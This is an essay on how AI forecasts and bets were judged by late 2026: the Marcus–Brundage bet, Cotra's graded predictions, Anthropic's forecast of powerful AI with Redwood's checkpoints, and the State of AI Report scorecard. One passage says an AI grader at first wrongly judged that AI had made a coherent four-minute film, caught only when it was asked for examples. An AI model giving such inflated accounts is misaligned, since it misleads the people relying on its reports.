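*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000). Soon afterwards, the 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*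 gave him a 17% chance. The bet is a weaker test of belief than its odds suggest, because both men pledged to donate their full sums whoever wins, and the winner only chooses where the $22,000 goes.

They left out robotics. Some of the remaining tasks are much easier to judge than others.

| Task | What judges can check | What they must decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Answers about plot and characters | Whether the AI knows "when to laugh" |
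| Follow a new novel | The same | Whether it understands more than the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Invented facts | Whether they are engaging |
| Learn a new video game within hours | Progress in the game | How many games amount to "almost any" |
| Write legal briefs | Invented cases | Whether the brief is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length, and any bugs that testers find | How long testers must search |
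| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Whether the computer accepts them | Whether the formal version means what the paper meant |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | How much people helped | The calibre |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same | The calibre |
| Make Nobel-calibre, "paradigm-shifting" discoveries | The same | The calibre |

Marcus and Brundage have clarified two tasks in their bet. The biographies and obituaries must now match *New York Times* obituaries in length and quality. The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, which could include one that relies on hundreds of pages nobody has formalised. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he discussed the task with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. The AI must now convert 20 papers out of 20. The background for each paper must already be in libraries of formal mathematics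 or need only a limited amount of further reading, though the terms still don't specify the limit.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and three of them require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. AI must therefore complete at least one of those three for him to win. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery, but a judge could object that Levent Alpöge guided the search, that mathematics has no Nobel Prize, or that solving an old problem doesn't shift a paradigm.

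In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on September 2 that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. After OpenAI released Astra the next day, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. But the grader in *2025 in AI predictions* had judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025.

Marcus is one of the bettors, and he was answering a different question from the one the judges will face. The judges have to decide whether each task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. By that standard, some tasks look closer to feasible than his count suggests. AGI Society cites Astra's results on games it had to work out without instructions, although those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. A system that can help produce 17 million lines of checked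 proof may also be able to formalise 20 papers, but that is a different job. The bettors could avoid a long argument by arranging funded attempts before the deadline.

A bet also needs two willing people. On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His previous deadline, the end of 2026, had not yet passed. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk $1 million on this prediction and on the one from 2024, and got no reply either time. Silence from someone as rich as Musk is weak evidence that he doubts his forecast, but without a bet, the forecast has no agreed terms and no judge.

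### Beaten "in spirit"

Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, graded ten of her predictions on August 13 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones.

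| Field | Easier task (80%) | Verdict in August | Harder task (20%) | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
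| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

The prediction about the paper was the hardest to judge. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and Cotra announced on X that the prediction had failed. Several people replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She accepted that this made the outcome ambiguous, but felt that the prediction had failed "in spirit" because in January she had been "mostly thinking about the math itself". She added that, read strictly, it might still hold until the end of the year because AI still writes so badly.

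If AI manages four of the easier tasks by December 31 and none of the other harder ones, Cotra's average Brier score will be 0.10 with the paper counted as not done and 0.16 with it counted as done. Her reading is believable partly because it makes her score worse. She could have avoided the problem by making separate predictions about finding a publishable result and writing it up without help.

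The *Pokémon* verdict also depended on a choice Cotra made afterwards, which this time favoured her forecast. Anthropic's Fable model finished one of the games in about 50 hours, which she thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. She then argued that the fairest comparison was computation, and that a child's brain does far more of it. In January she hadn't specified whether "as well as" referred to hours or computation.

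Cotra had two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the grading. Fable at first judged that AI had already made the four-minute film. When she asked both models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Asking for a specific example is also a useful check on human graders.

Litt faced a similar question that month. In March 2025 he had bet Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, at three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded in early August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. He said AI had not yet written such a paper but would very soon.

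Litt both took part in the bet and judged the papers. This did no harm because he was willing to lose. But a concession is only a forecast, so anyone compiling a forecasting record should wait for the paper. Litt has also changed his mind about what the paper would show. He had assumed that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but now says this is "definitely not true".

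### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic made a forecast with much higher stakes that is coming due now. In a March 2025 post about its advice to the US government, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, points out that Anthropic's advice said only that such systems "could emerge" by about early 2027. That wording is compatible with almost any outcome. Redwood took Anthropic to mean a chance of around 50%, while its own estimate was 6%.

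To make the forecast checkable, Redwood listed three things that powerful AI should be able to do. It should be able to run AI research without human help at least roughly as fast as people do now, do the remote work of most companies and laboratories in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. Redwood would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. People could still dispute the result if AI can do the first but not the others.

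Redwood also wanted evidence before then, so it worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It used the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed to about 60% of its length.

| Date | What Redwood would expect if Anthropic is right |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
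| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

These are Redwood's dates, not Anthropic's, and they assume fairly smooth progress. Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row.

Progress has probably been faster than Redwood expected. AI Futures Project concluded from METR's November report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Redwood had guessed that even engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about that much. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be ahead of the September row. But the measurement behind the 1.7 estimate is very uncertain, and AI may also be helping with research decisions, in which case a smaller engineering speedup could produce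 the same overall gain.

Full automation is a much higher standard. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Redwood had said that even if the June prediction came true, it would raise its estimate of the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%. Anthropic's forecast is therefore still open, but it will come true only if progress is very rapid over the next seven months.

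Someone who gives equal weight to Anthropic's 50% forecast and Redwood's 6% forecast should become 89% confident in Anthropic's view if powerful AI arrives in time, and 35% confident if it doesn't. In March 2025, Dario Amodei also gave a looser forecast of Nobel-level AI in many fields within two to four years. If the earlier date passes without powerful AI, Anthropic should record the miss before pointing to the later date.

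### What partial credit does to a record

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has made up to ten predictions about the following twelve months each year since 2018, and it grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

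The scoring of partial hits matters most for the latest predictions, which had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they get half credit and 70% if they count in full.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree. Some of the grades are generous. One forecast was that small image-recognition models would match the best existing score with a tenth of the parameters. It was graded a "hit" because of a model that scored 89.53%, against a best score of 90.88%, with about a fifth of the parameters. Another "hit" required more than $100 million of investment in organisations dedicated to AI alignment, and the evidence was money raised by Anthropic, which sells AI models. Other grades are strict. A forecast that a breakthrough in quantum computing would lead to at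 least five start-ups got only partial credit because the authors counted about four.

The authors say they never edit a prediction after publishing it. But according to their scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a forecast about AI chip companies to "acquires or builds", and the forecast counted as a hit.

Many of the failed forecasts expected events too soon. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That hadn't happened by 2019, though chips were central to US export controls by 2022. The authors still count this as a miss because they hold that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

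A 48% hit rate can't be judged without knowing how many predictions the authors expected to get right. They point out that most of their predictions are about unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison, but they don't attach probabilities. Cotra's 80% and 20% make it possible to compare expected and actual results. One of the authors' nine open forecasts will be especially hard to grade because it reads only "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI.

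### Too much or too little

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but their forecasts were still too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

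*2025 in AI predictions* found nearly the opposite, that most of the forecasts it graded had overestimated AI. But it used a convenience sample of public statements, and people who expect a lot to happen in the next year are more likely to make public predictions than people who expect little. Surveys reduce this problem by asking every respondent for a number.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the year and the measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. They argued that companies train models specifically for the test and that scores usually rise quickly from the level AI had reached. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

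Cotra's forecasts for 2025, which she reviewed on Planned Obsolescence, were too high for nearly every benchmark and much too low for revenue. She expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Some of the error may have come from the survey she was answering, which listed revenue of about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024. A friend of hers estimated $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to that figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, which is 21% too low instead of 44%. Survey organisers should therefore publish the source of any starting figure they give forecasters, and explain what happens if someone corrects it.

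### Judges and disputed wording

People making a forecast should name a judge with no stake in the result, and a replacement, before anyone knows the answer. Marcus and Brundage made a good start by requiring a panel that both accept, but their published terms don't name its members. Agreeing on them will be harder if AI has done seven tasks by late 2027 and the result depends on whether a screenplay qualifies.

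When a question's wording and its intention lead to different verdicts, graders can publish both. The score should follow the wording, because otherwise forecasters can choose whichever intention suits them. The verdict on the intention is still useful for writing the next question.

If the wording of a condition is ambiguous, judges can estimate the probability that the event met it and weight the score accordingly. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 60% chance that AI has met Cotra's condition about the journal paper. Her 20% forecast would score 0.64 if it had and 0.04 if it hadn't, so the weighted score is 0.40. Weighting the score this way doesn't reward her for misstating her belief, as long as she can't influence the panel.

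Partial credit works best when the forecaster sets the levels beforehand. The forecaster could have split the prediction about quantum start-ups into three, for at least one, at least three and at least five, each with a probability. The grader would then not have had to decide how much credit to give for four.

### Whether being right about speed means being right about danger

In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the AI experts worried more about extinction than the superforecasters did, and they forecast AI benchmark results more accurately. But participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the experts' better benchmark forecasts are weak evidence that they are more likely to be right about extinction.

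Fast progress is mainly evidence about how soon AI will surpass people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic gave AI a 90% chance of doing so in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If a catastrophe requires AI that capable, becoming certain that such AI will arrive would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 0.13%. Progress should raise it further only if AI is more dangerous when it comes sooner, for example because people have less time to prepare. That is plausible, but none of the graded forecasts tests it.

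In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI systems. By August, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think she should automatically raise those estimates in response, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. If people are still in control on December 31, her 0.5% forecast will get an almost perfect Brier score, but so would a forecast of 0% or 2%.
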